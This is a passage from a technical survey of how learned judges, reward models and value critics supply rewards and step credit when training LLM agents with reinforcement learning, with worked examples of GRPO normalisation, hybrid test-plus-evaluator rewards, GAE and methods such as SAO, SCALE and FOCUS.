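| 32K | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64K | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128K | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256K | 100% | 74.4% |

With a 16K context limit, selection was no better than taking a single attempt, because the evaluator could score almost none of the trajectories. Hard tasks tend to produce the longest trajectories, so a short limit discards correct solutions on the tasks where they are rare. Raising the limit from 128K to 256K added 1.4 points but let the evaluator read only 0.5% more trajectories, so some of that gain may be chance.

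### A judge that writes its reasons first

A developer can't tell from a one-word answer why an attempt failed, and the evaluator can't work through the evidence before giving it. The evaluator could instead write an analysis and then a verdict, but each score would take more time and compute.

Yang and colleagues built such a judge to replace GPT-4.1, which had supplied the rewards for their web agent. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on GPT-4.1's judgements of 12,500 of the agent's attempts, so that it would produce both the reasons and the verdict. Training a small model on a larger one's output is called distillation. The judge ends its response with SUCCESS or NOT SUCCESS, and a short program converts this to 1 or 0. The program checks for NOT SUCCESS first, because that phrase also contains the word SUCCESS. If it finds neither, the attempt gets 0.

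On 500 held-out attempts, the distilled judge agreed with GPT-4.1 89.8% of the time. This shows how well it copies GPT-4.1, which is itself sometimes wrong. If GPT-4.1 is right 90% of the time, the distilled judge's accuracy could be anywhere from about 80%, if it disagrees only where GPT-4.1 is right, to almost 100%, if it corrects all of GPT-4.1's mistakes. If the disagreements are unrelated to those mistakes, its accuracy is about 82%.

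On a harder test, the AgentRewardBench trajectories also used to test WebJudge, the distilled judge had a precision of 72.8% and a recall of 72.5%. More than a quarter of the attempts it accepted were therefore failures, and it rejected more than a quarter of the successes. Yang and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound, because the agents in that set use different commands and their records lack the feedback messages that the judge normally reads. Distillation is probably not the main cause of the errors, since a simple GPT-4o judge had a precision of only 68.1% on the same set.

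Hu and Chong used unit tests to determine whether each attempt at a coding task succeeded, and used a stronger model, GPT-5.5, only to explain why. They gave it pairs of attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed, and had it explain what made the difference. They then adapted each explanation into an assessment of a single attempt and fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 10,390 of these assessments.

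The second stage was reinforcement learning on roughly ten times as many attempts, which had test results but no explanations. The evaluator was now the policy being trained, and it wrote eight assessments of each attempt. A program gave each assessment a reward of +1 if its verdict matched the test results and −1 if it didn't, and GRPO used these rewards to update the evaluator's weights.

| Stage | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures rejected |
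|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57% | 85% | 0.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 66% | 67% | 62% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 64% |

Two thirds of the test attempts were successes, so a judge that always answered YES would also score 66%. The fine-tuned judge is far more useful because it catches most failures. Reinforcement learning then mainly taught it to accept more of the successes. Some of this gain may come from the additional data rather than the change of method, since no experiment separated the two.

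The final judge still accepted 5,278 of the 14,704 failed attempts, or more than a third. If a policy succeeded in only 10% of its attempts, a judge with the same error rates would accept about four failures for every success. The judge also did much worse on some tasks than others. On tasks from the R2E-Gym collection, its accuracy was 62%, lower than the 68% it would have scored by always answering YES. A single agent produced all the training and test attempts, so the results don't show how well the judge would assess a different agent.

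Rewarding a judge only for its verdict does not directly reward good reasoning. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with a related kind of evaluator, which predicts, without running the new version, whether a proposed change to a machine-learning program will improve it. They fine-tuned the evaluator on critiques by Gemini 3.1 Pro, then used GRPO to reward predictions that matched real runs. When the evaluator could reason in any format, GRPO lowered its accuracy from 54.6% to 40.3%, and its analyses became shorter and more superficial. When it had to compare the two programs on a fixed list of criteria, GRPO raised its accuracy from 55.6% to 60.7%.

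It is also unclear how useful such reasons are as training data. Gemini wrote about 24% of its critiques in that project after the researchers had told it the correct outcome. An explanation written with hindsight can sound convincing even if nobody could have predicted the outcome from it. GPT-5.5's explanations carry a similar risk because it wrote them by comparing two attempts, while the finished judge is given only one.

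### A ranking model trained on pairs

Comparing two attempts is sometimes easier than judging how good either one is. Gong and colleagues used this idea to train a reward model for an agent that answers questions using web search and code. They collected two attempts at each of 10,000 questions and had a 32-billion-parameter model rewrite the poor ones. They then paired each rewrite that passed their quality checks with its original, which gave 7,178 pairs.

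The reward model gives every trajectory a number $r_\phi(q, \tau)$, where $q$ is the question. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into preferences, takes the probability that $\tau^+$ is better than $\tau^-$ to be $\sigma(r_\phi(q,\tau^+) - r_\phi(q,\tau^-))$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(r_\phi(q, \tau^+) - r_\phi(q, \tau^-)\right)\right]$$

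A ranking model's estimate of which trajectory is better depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the first trajectory a 73% chance of being better, and so do scores of 12 and 11. An advantage is that the difficulty of the question cancels out, because both trajectories in a pair answer the same question. The disadvantage is that a score of 2 can only be interpreted by comparing it with another score, whereas a classifier's 0.75 is itself an estimate of the chance of success.

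Gong and colleagues count negative scores as zero in the reward, which is rather arbitrary because nothing in the loss determines where zero lies. They also add the score to the reward only if the final answer earns some credit. This rule is more sensible, since a polished trajectory with a completely wrong answer gains nothing from its score.

In 5,687 pairs (79%), the original trajectory was rated worse because its answer was wrong. In the rest, its answer was correct but its style was rated worse. A formula scored style, giving 40% of the marks for avoiding words such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "recheck", 30% for being short and 30% for not repeating phrases. The pass mark was 0.86, so a single "maybe" made a trajectory fail by limiting its score to 0.6. Hedging therefore appears in the reward model's training data only in trajectories that the model should score lower. That could discourage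 an agent from double-checking its work or admitting doubt.

In each pair, only the better trajectory comes from the rewriting model, so the reward model can reduce its loss by recognising the rewriter's style instead of judging the reasoning. Taking both trajectories from the same source would avoid this.

### A critic trained on real use

Critics that Wang and colleagues trained on benchmark data alone did no better than chance on real work. Their label for real work is code survival, the share of the agent's code that is still there when the users merge the finished change into their project. For a segment of work $s$,

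$$\text{survival}(s) = \frac{\sum_{c \in C_s} \text{lines of } c \text{ in the merged change}}{\sum_{c \in C_s} \text{all lines of } c}$$

where $C_s$ is the set of commits (saved code changes) that came from the segment. If the agent commits 200 lines and 150 of them are in the merged version, survival is 0.75.

This measures whether people kept the code, which depends only partly on whether it was correct. People keep bugs that nobody notices, and they remove good code if they decide against the feature. The matching also uses file paths, so renaming a file before the merge would make its lines count as lost.

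Because survival labels are so scarce, the researchers added labels that every segment could have. They used OpenAI's o3 to check each segment for 24 features, which they call rubrics. Thirteen are faults of the agent, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed command three or more times. Nine describe the user's reply, for instance whether it contains a correction or a request to undo the work, and two cover infrastructure failures. In outline, the loss is

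$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{s \in \text{labelled}} \ell(\hat{y}_s, y_s) + \sum_{\text{all } s} \sum_{k=1}^{24} \ell(\hat{f}_{s,k}, f_{s,k})$$

Here $y_s$ is the survival label, $f_{s,k}$ is o3's label for feature $k$, the hats mark the critic's predictions, and $\ell$ penalises the difference between prediction and label. The loss omits features of the user's reply when there is no reply. The second sum lets the critic learn from the 97% of training segments whose outcome is unknown. The critic has 4 billion parameters and takes about one second per segment, while o3 takes 17.

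The critic's performance depended heavily on how the researchers turned code survival into a training target. When success required all the code to survive, the critic reached an AUC of 0.69 on held-out real work. When half was enough, AUC fell to 0.54, and when the critic had to predict the exact fraction that survived, it was 0.51, practically chance.

Adding the rubrics did not clearly help either. It raised AUC from 0.65 to 0.69 when the target was complete survival, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.58 in a parallel experiment where the target was whether the users merged the change at all.

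One reason may be that the faults o3 looks for have little to do with what happens to the code. On two coding benchmarks, attempts with too little testing succeeded 14 to 21 percentage points less often than others, but in real use the difference was one point. Attempts that got stuck in a loop succeeded 19 to 20 points less often on the benchmarks but 6 points more often in real use. Users may repair such faults before merging, or the outcome labels may be too noisy to show the damage. The clearest warning sign in real use was a request to undo the agent's work, which was associated with a 13-point drop in success. That request comes after the segment ends, so the critic has to predict it from the agent's behaviour alone.

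## Using the evaluator's score as the reward for a finished trajectory

The simplest way to use a trained evaluator in reinforcement learning is to let the agent finish, have the evaluator score the whole trajectory once, and use that score as the reward. This avoids having to estimate how much each step was worth, but it gives every step the same credit.

### From one score to every token

Under GRPO the policy attempts each task $G$ times, and the attempts earn rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

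$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad \bar{R} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j - \bar{R})^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token the agent wrote in attempt $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$, whichever turn it belongs to.

Papers differ in how they combine the values computed for each token. Yang and colleagues average over the tokens within a turn and then sum over the turns, so an attempt with 30 turns has about three times the weight of one with 10. An earlier version of the method also divided by the number of turns, but they dropped that step because it weakens the signal from hard tasks, which take more turns. *SWE-RM* uses GSPO, a variant of GRPO that applies clipping to the whole trajectory instead of to each token, based on the average change in its tokens' log-probabilities.

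### Small differences become large updates

Suppose four attempts at the kettle task all fail, and the evaluator scores them 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.15. The mean is 0.12 and the standard deviation is about 0.019.

| Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.02 | −1.07 |
| 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.11 | −0.01 | −0.53 |
| 0.15 | +0.03 | +1.60 |

If one of the four had succeeded, and the rewards had been 1, 0, 0 and 0, the success would have had an advantage of +1.73. Training therefore reinforces the best-looking failure almost as strongly as it would a real success. That attempt may have come closer to buying the right kettle, or it may just have ended with a more confident message, but the formula gives it the same advantage either way. The advantages would also be nearly the same if all the differences in score were ten times smaller.

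Normalisation helps when an evaluator makes the same error on every attempt at a task. If it scores every attempt 0.2 too high, for example, subtracting the mean removes the error. Only errors that differ between attempts at the same task affect the update.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the scores in every group the same spread, whether the original spread came from quality or noise. If four failures are equally bad, their scores differ only because of noise, but the update is as large as it would be if they differed in quality. When the researchers trained a chat model on a reward model's scores, leaving out the division raised its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6%. It made little difference in mathematics,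 where a program gave exact rewards of 0 or 1. The researchers did not test agents, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

Rewards of 0 and 1 are safer here because their standard deviation is either zero or not very small. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate that for mixed 0/1 rewards in groups of eight, the largest scaling factor is at most 1.51 times the smallest. Fractional rewards have no such limit. In their work on recommendation systems, a title suggested by one of 40 people could earn the same advantage as one suggested by all 40. One training run with fractional rewards diverged, but another trained normally once the researchers controlled output length, so they treat this as a worst case.

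### What binary verdicts lose

A judge that outputs only yes or no would give all four failed kettle attempts a reward of 0, and the policy learns nothing from a group with equal rewards. The same happens when every attempt succeeds. Without $\epsilon$, the formula would be undefined for such a group, so *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual practice of setting the advantage to zero.

Yang and colleagues discard any group of five attempts that all receive the same reward, and keep sampling until they have 48 groups that differ in reward within the group. When they skipped this step, the number of useful groups varied from one update to the next and training became less stable.

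The loss can be large. If a policy succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a task, 59% of groups of five attempts contain no success. With 16 attempts per task, the number *SWE-RM* uses, this falls to 19%, but each task takes about three times as much compute to run. *SWE-RM* also removes tasks that are too easy or too hard before training.

Binary verdicts also let the evaluator's errors into the reward. If the policy can never complete a task and the evaluator wrongly accepts 15% of failures, with independent errors, it accepts at least one of five attempts in 56% of groups. When it accepts exactly one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2 and the other four get −0.5. Discarding tied groups makes this worse in one respect, because every group left on an impossible task contains an evaluator error.

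### Getting a signal from hard tasks

Continuous scores are attractive because they can distinguish between failures. One coding agent may find the right file and write a nearly correct fix, while another never gets past installing the software. A good continuous score ranks the first attempt higher, so the policy can learn from tasks it can't yet do. Successes differ too, and *SWE-TRACE* (2026) notes that a pass/fail reward cannot favour an efficient fix over one that took many pointless steps. However, small errors in a continuous score also reach the policy, while a yes/no verdict would often hide them.

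Some evidence suggests that ranking failures can help. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, had a coding policy compare pairs of its own failed attempts and decide which had made more progress. The policy could see a correct solution while judging, but not while working on the task. Adding small rewards based on these comparisons raised success on SWE-bench Verified by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points over training on test results alone. Random additional rewards of the same size did not produce the same gains, so the rankings probably contained useful information. But seeing a correct solution makes judging easier than it is for most evaluators, and open-ended web tasks may not have a solution to show.

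Another approach is to ignore groups whose scores barely differ. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, rank tasks by the variance of their rewards and train only on the top tasks that together make up a set share of the total variance. They found that low-variance tasks contribute little beyond regularisation, the terms in the objective that keep the policy close to its starting point or keep its outputs varied. These terms push in the same direction whatever the task, so the agent can drift towards stock reasoning that ignores what it was asked. Filtering improved results in several settings, including web navigation and coding.

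The group of four failed kettle attempts would be among the first dropped, because the variance of its scores is more than 500 times smaller than that of a group with one real success. Dropping such groups protects the policy from noise, but it also removes the signal on hard tasks, which was the reason for using continuous scores. High variance isn't always a good sign either, because an erratic evaluator also produces it. A developer could instead round the scores to 0 or 1 at some threshold, which removes small differences but brings back tied groups.

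### Adding the evaluator's score to a test result

When tests exist, the evaluator can supplement them instead of replacing them. *SWE-RM* adds the evaluator's score $s$, between 0 and 1, to a base reward that depends on how the attempt ended.

| How the attempt ended | Reward | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| The code passes the tests | $1 + s$ | 1 to 2 |
| The agent finished, but the code fails | $s$ | 0 to 1 |
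| The agent did not finish | $-0.5 + s$ | −0.5 to 0.5 |

A resolved attempt earns at least 1 and an unresolved one at most 1, so the evaluator's score can never raise a failure above a success. The two tie only if the success scores 0 and the failure scores 1. The score therefore mainly affects how resolved attempts rank against each other and how unresolved attempts rank against each other. Among unresolved attempts, it can outweigh the penalty for not finishing. For example, an unfinished attempt with a score of 0.8 earns 0.3, more than a finished failure with a score of 0.2.

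This hybrid reward did better in the paper's experiments than the tests or the evaluator alone, but it guarantees only that passing attempts get higher rewards than failing ones, not that their advantages are positive. Suppose three attempts pass the tests with evaluator scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and a fourth fails with a score of 0.3. The rewards are 1.9, 1.9, 1.2 and 0.3, with a mean of 1.325. The third attempt passed, but its normalized advantage is −0.19, so training makes it less likely. With the tests alone, its advantage would have been +0.58. The change is an improvement if the low score reflects a defect that the tests missed, and a mistake if the code is good.

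The guarantee also has no effect when every attempt fails. If all four failed attempts finished, their rewards are just the evaluator's scores, and the hybrid reward gives the same advantages as in the kettle example. If an unfair test rejects a correct fix, the evaluator can't raise its reward above that of a fix that passed.

It is also unclear how well the evaluator can rank attempts within each class. Its training labels were only YES or NO, depending on whether the attempt passed the tests, so it was not directly trained to recognize that one success was better than another or that one failure was closer to working. A higher score means that the attempt looks more like those that passed. This may often correspond to real progress, but the training doesn't ensure that it does.

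Other projects give the evaluator a narrower role. Gong and colleagues count its score only when the answer earns some credit, so it adds no signal when every answer is wrong. They also cap the total reward. In their main experiment, Wu, Zhao and colleagues use the score only for failures. Every success earns 1 and failures earn between −0.15 and 0.15 depending on their rank, so successes never get a negative advantage. The small range limits the evaluator's influence when a group contains both successes and failures, but not when a group contains only failures and the trainer divides by the standard deviation. In that case, rewards of −0.15, 0, 0 and 0.15 would become advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41.

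### Format errors and step limits

Some of the reward usually comes from simple rules. Yang and colleagues require each of the agent's responses to close its reasoning section properly and contain a command that the software can read. They give −1 to an attempt that ends because of repeated format errors. Gong and colleagues also give −1 for a badly formatted output.

These penalties affect the other attempts in the group. If one of five attempts earns −1 for its format and the other four fail without a penalty, the rewards are no longer all equal. The badly formatted attempt gets an advantage of −2, and the other four each get +0.5. This teaches the policy to write valid commands, which it must do before it can succeed at any task. It also slightly reinforces everything else the four failed attempts did, including their mistakes.

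Yang and colleagues give a reward of 0, without calling the judge, to any attempt that reaches the step limit, runs out of context or ends without a final answer. If the judge times out, they leave the attempt out of the update, because a 0 would penalize the policy for an infrastructure fault.

The step limit therefore affects the reward. Under a limit of 15 steps, an agent that would have ordered the right kettle at step 18 earns the same reward as one that would never have ordered it. But a higher limit allows longer attempts, which are slow to run, and an inexperienced policy may waste the extra steps. Yang and colleagues got the best results by training with a limit of 15 steps and then raising it to 30. On the WebVoyager benchmark, this agent succeeded on 74.1% of tasks, compared with 70.1% for an agent trained only with the 15-step limit and 66.7% for one trained only with the 30-step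 limit. The differences on their two harder benchmarks were 2 percentage points or less.

### What judging costs

The 43,200 GPT-4.1 verdicts for a typical training run in that project cost about $545, or 1.3 cents each. The main run also used about 300 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs, so the verdicts cost less than the GPU time if a GPU-hour costs more than $1.82.

Many of these verdicts probably never affect the policy. Ninety rounds of training with 48 groups of five use 21,600 attempts, half the number of judge calls. Most of the other calls presumably went to tied groups, which the trainer can detect only after the judge has scored them.

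The researchers' distilled 8-billion-parameter judge removes the fee but needs its own hardware. The agent trained with it averaged 68.3% on the three web benchmarks, compared with 68.4% for the agent trained with GPT-4.1. *SWE-RM* keeps costs down by generating only one word per trajectory. Most of its computation goes to processing the input, which a GPU can do in parallel, and it can run on two A100 GPUs even with a context of 256,000 tokens.

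Comparing attempts in pairs takes more computation because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size. Scoring 16 attempts separately takes 16 judgments, while comparing every pair takes 120. Wu, Zhao and colleagues reduce the work by comparing only failures. They also shorten each record before judging, keeping the agent's actions but removing its reasoning and cutting long tool outputs.

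## Using a learned value function to credit individual steps

A single score for a finished attempt does not show which steps contributed to it. A value function can provide this information because it produces an estimate after every step. In this section, "critic" means a value function.

### Credit as a change in the chance of success

When the final reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected reward is simply the probability of success:

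$$V^{\pi}(h_t) = \Pr_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[R(\tau) = 1 \mid h_t\right]$$

Suppose the web agent is partway through the kettle task and has a 40% chance of ending up with the right order. It applies the free-delivery filter, and its chance rises to 70%. The natural credit for that action is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, even if the agent later ruins the attempt at the checkout. This difference is the one-step error, or temporal-difference error:

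$$\delta_t = V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t) \;\; \text{for } t < T, \qquad \delta_T = R(\tau) - V(h_T)$$

After the last action there is nothing left to predict, so the actual reward replaces the next value. The textbook formula also allows for rewards at earlier steps and a discount on later ones, but most of the agents here get a single reward at the end.

If the value function is exact, the one-step error is correct on average. Averaged over the website's possible responses, $V(h_{t+1})$ is the expected reward after the agent takes action $a_t$. Subtracting $V(h_t)$, the expected reward before the agent chose, gives the advantage of that action. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) make this argument in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* and note that it fails when the value function is wrong.

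The alternative is to wait for the real outcome. Adding up all the errors from step $t$ to the end cancels the intermediate values and leaves $R(\tau) - V(h_t)$. This relies much less on the value function, but it mixes the effect of one action with the luck and mistakes of every later step. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues tested on simulated robots learning to walk, lets the developer choose a point in between:

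$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l \, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Say the action after the filter lowers the value from 0.7 to 0.6, and the one after that ends the attempt. The three errors are +0.3, −0.1 and −0.6 if the attempt fails, and +0.3, −0.1 and +0.4 if it succeeds. The credit for applying the filter then depends on $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | Attempt fails | Attempt succeeds |
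|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.35 |
| 0.95 | −0.34 | +0.57 |
| 1 | −0.40 | +0.60 |

With language models, the sum usually runs over tokens instead of actions, so even a $\lambda$ close to 1 may be too small. At 0.95 per token, an outcome 100 tokens away has a weight of only 0.6%. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets $\lambda = 1 - 1/(1.5\,l)$ for a trajectory of $l$ tokens, so the outcome keeps a weight of about one half at the first token regardless of the trajectory's length. The method also skips tool outputs, comparing the value at the last token of one action with the value at the first token of the next. Using one value per turn scored 87.3% at best on the AIME 2025 mathematics benchmark, compared with 89.8% for one value per token.

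### Three degrees of trust

How much harm a wrong value function does depends on how it enters the update.

| Role of the value function | What determines an action's weight | Effect of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline ($\lambda = 1$) | The real final reward minus $V(h_t)$ | More noise, no bias |
| Bootstrapping ($\lambda < 1$) | Later value estimates, with the real reward discounted | A biased gradient |
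| Reward | The estimate alone | A different goal |

The first row follows from a short calculation. The baseline $V(h_t)$ doesn't depend on which action the policy picks, so its average contribution to the gradient is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)\, V(h_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t) = V(h_t)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The error still costs something. If the true chance of success is 0.4 and the critic's estimate is 0.9, the average squared weight is 0.49, about twice the 0.24 it would be with the right estimate. The policy needs more attempts to learn the same thing, though it learns the same thing in the end. (PPO's clipping and its reuse of slightly old data make this only approximately true in practice.)

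Bootstrapping means using the critic's own later estimates in place of some of the real outcome. Suppose the critic raises its estimate of the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7 when the agent puts a $75 kettle in the basket, although the true chance is then 0.05. With $\lambda = 0$, the agent's mistake receives +0.3 credit every time, and the eventual failure counts against whichever later action lowers the estimate. More attempts don't help if the estimate stays wrong. Schulman and colleagues consider this kind of error, called bias, worse than noise because it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

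They also describe GAE as a system in which each rise in estimated value adds a bonus and each fall subtracts one. At $\lambda = 1$, later deductions fully cancel the bonus for reaching an overrated state by the end of the attempt. At lower values of $\lambda$, those later deductions count for less, so part of the undeserved bonus remains. Continued training on real outcomes should gradually correct the critic and shrink that bonus.

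This correction does not happen when the estimate is itself the reward. If the critic overrates some kind of history, the policy that earns the most reward is the one that produces such histories, and a more effective optimiser finds it sooner. Developers accept this risk when they use a frozen value network's output as the reward, or when they score unfinished attempts and never run them to the end.

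### Why critics went out of fashion and came back

For a while, most work on language models did not use a critic. In *Lecture 4*, Lambert lists four models in a standard PPO setup: the policy, the value function, a frozen reference copy of the policy, and the reward model. For a policy with seven billion parameters, each takes about 14 gigabytes of memory, not counting the extra memory needed for training. GRPO removes the value function, along with the code for GAE and the problem of initializing the critic well. According to a summary of Lambert's book by its publisher, Manning, GAE is becoming less central to language models as methods without a value function spread.

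Group averages cause delays on long tasks because, under GRPO, the trainer can't compute any advantage until the slowest attempt in the group has finished. In asynchronous training, where the policy's weights change while agents are still working, the faster attempts are out of date by then. Some settings allow only one attempt per request, as when feedback comes from a live user, so there is no group to average.

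GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is the most prominent case of a return to critics. Z.ai's announcement, *GLM-5.2* (17 June 2026), presents it as a model for long tasks, with a context of one million tokens. Z.ai had trained earlier GLM models with GRPO. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attempts at the new tasks were so long that the team divided them into pieces, which it could not easily average, so it switched to PPO with a critic. The difficulty makes sense because GRPO compares each attempt with the average of a group that started from the same point, and later pieces of different attempts start from different histories.

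Hou and colleagues describe the method, SAO, and report that it was used to train GLM-5.2. The paper's two lead authors were interns at Z.ai. The research firm SemiAnalysis also lists SAO among the techniques behind GLM-5.2 and its successor. SAO makes one attempt per task and updates the policy as attempts arrive. A batch of 128 attempts therefore covers 128 tasks, while GRPO with groups of eight would cover 16.

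GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 coding benchmark, up from 62.0 for GLM-5.1, according to Z.ai's repository page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. This gain is weak evidence of the critic's effect, because the architecture and context length also changed. In the controlled comparison by Hou and colleagues, a 30-billion-parameter model solved 29.8% of SWE-bench Verified after SAO and 27.0% after a stabilised version of GRPO. The difference is 14 tasks, which could be chance. SAO's lead of about four points on each of four mathematics benchmarks, with Python as a tool, is better evidence for SAO.

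The same experiments show that a good critic needs careful training. The researchers pretrained it on a large set of attempts, updated it twice for every policy update, and froze its attention layers because training them was unstable. With one update instead of two, the score on AIME 2025 fell from 97.3% to 95.0%, and with the attention layers unfrozen it fell to 90.6%. A much simpler baseline, the average of the last eight rewards on the same task, reached 79.8%.

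Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, tried to reproduce SAO without the pretraining, because Z.ai had not released its value model. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, either in a single response or with repeated calls to Python. They tracked the critic's explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than a constant guess, and negative for worse ones. When policy updates began, explained variance was about −3 on the single-response task and −5 on the tool task, so the first updates mostly reflected the critic's errors.

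On the tool task, the agent trained with a critic was 6.0 points behind GRPO after 100 steps and 1.4 points ahead after 500. On single responses, GRPO was still 1.7 points ahead at the end. These final margins are small, but the pattern fits the theory, because an agent that plans, runs code and reads the result has more distinct decisions to credit than one that writes a single solution. The researchers propose starting with group averages while the critic learns, then switching to single attempts once its predictions are good enough. In their experiments, this matched or beat GRPO early on and ended higher.

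### A good forecast can still rank actions badly

A critic can explain much of the variance in final rewards just by distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones, even if it gives every action within a task the same value. High explained variance therefore doesn't show that the critic can credit individual steps, which depends entirely on differences in value between actions within a task.

Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, directly tested whether a PPO critic ranks possible next actions correctly. They took unfinished attempts from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. From each attempt they sampled several next actions, continued from each action to the end of the task several times, and compared the critic's ranking with the measured results. The rankings often matched near the end of a task, but in the third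 of cases furthest from the end, the critic's ranking was close to chance. Its accuracy also rose and fell during training instead of improving steadily.

Part of this decline may come from measurement noise. An early action usually changes the chance of success only slightly, by too little to detect in a handful of runs. If two actions succeed 55% and 50% of the time, and each gets eight runs, the better one comes out ahead in only about 60% of the comparisons that aren't tied, so even a perfect critic would look mediocre on such pairs. But the practical problem remains, because the policy update uses the critic's ordering even when the true differences are small.

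Their remedy, SCALE, gives the critic a second output, $p_t$, which predicts whether the task will eventually succeed. The change $p_{t+1} - p_t$ plays the part of the one-step error, and a sum like GAE's turns these changes into a second advantage $\hat{A}^S_t$. Training adds it to the usual advantage $\hat{A}^V_t$:

$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{A}^V_t + \beta\, c\, \hat{A}^S_t$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant, and $c$, between 0 and 1, measures how reliable the success predictions currently are. It is the product of the predictions' explained variance and the fraction by which their mean squared error falls below that of always predicting the batch's success rate. These two scores are equal when the average prediction matches that success rate, so an explained variance of 0.4 then gives $c = 0.16$.

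With a 7-billion-parameter model, SCALE succeeded on 83.8% of WebShop tasks. Ordinary PPO reached 68.7%, GRPO 66.1% and the best competing method 79.7%. On ALFWorld, SCALE reached 97.4%, compared with 94.5% for the best competing method. These are averages of three runs.

It is less clear why the second output helps. When the only reward is a final 0 or 1, the expected reward and the probability of success are the same, apart from any discount, so the second output should be redundant. It may help because it trains with a different loss, or because some of these benchmarks also reward partial success. Removing it lowered the score on the AppWorld tool-use benchmark from 49.1% to 39.9%, but PPO scored 26.7%, so more than half of the gain over PPO came from other parts of the method. Another weakness is that both scores used in the reliability weight measure overall prediction, which the researchers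 had just shown can be decent while the ordering of actions is close to chance.

### Checking the critic with fresh attempts

A trainer can also estimate the value of an unfinished attempt without a critic by saving the state, letting the current policy finish from there several times, and taking the share of those runs that succeed. VinePPO, an earlier method, does this at each step, which takes a lot of compute when every continuation may need dozens of tool calls.

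Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, keep a critic and spend the extra continuations where they should most reduce its error. In their main settings, the expected benefit of one more continuation is

$$g = \frac{2\hat{e}^2 + (N-1)\,\hat{\sigma}^2}{(N+1)^3}$$

where $N$ is the number of outcomes already seen from that state, $\hat{e}^2$ is the estimated squared error of the critic, and $\hat{\sigma}^2$ is the estimated variance of the next outcome. Suppose there has been one outcome so far. If the critic's estimate was 0.9 and the attempt failed, $g$ is 0.071. If the estimate was 0.5, $g$ is 0.031 whatever happened, and if the estimate was 0.9 and the attempt succeeded, it is 0.005. So the method goes first to states where the critic was confident and the outcome contradicted it, and then to states where the critic was unsure.

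The refined value is a weighted average that counts the critic's estimate as one observation. If three continuations from the state valued at 0.9 all run straight to failure, its value drops to 0.9/4, or about 0.23. The policy's credit is calculated from the differences between refined values, and the critic is trained on the measured results. Credit is assigned to each segment between compactions, the points where the agent replaces its long history with a summary.

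On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult research questions, a 9-billion-parameter agent answered 55.4% correctly when trained with FOCUS, 48.2% with GRPO and 46.6% with VinePPO, all with the same generation budget per step. The 90% confidence interval for the gain over GRPO is 2.4 to 12.1 points. On DeonticBench, which tests the application of statutes and airline rules, the gain was 4.1 points. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the gain was only 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

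Choosing the states well seems to matter. On DeonticBench, using the same budget on random states gave 52.7%, about the same as GRPO's 52.4%, while FOCUS reached 56.5%. Another rule, which favours states likely to lead to both successes and failures, reached 55.9%, so the exact formula may matter less than having a sensible one. Step credit also seems to prevent a failure seen with GRPO. Late in training, GRPO's agents made far fewer tool calls and increasingly submitted an answer right after a compaction, even when they still needed to read more. The researchers suspect that giving the whole attempt one score makes such early submissions easy to reinforce.

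Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, replace the critic with a judge but don't use the judge's opinion as credit. Their method, ProVer, works on groups that contain both successes and failures:

1. A language model compares a successful attempt with the failed ones and proposes the short run of turns that made the difference.
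2. The trainer restores the states just before and just after those turns and lets the current policy finish several times from each.
3. If the success rate is higher afterwards, the trainer adds the difference, times a constant, to the GRPO advantage of the tokens in those turns.

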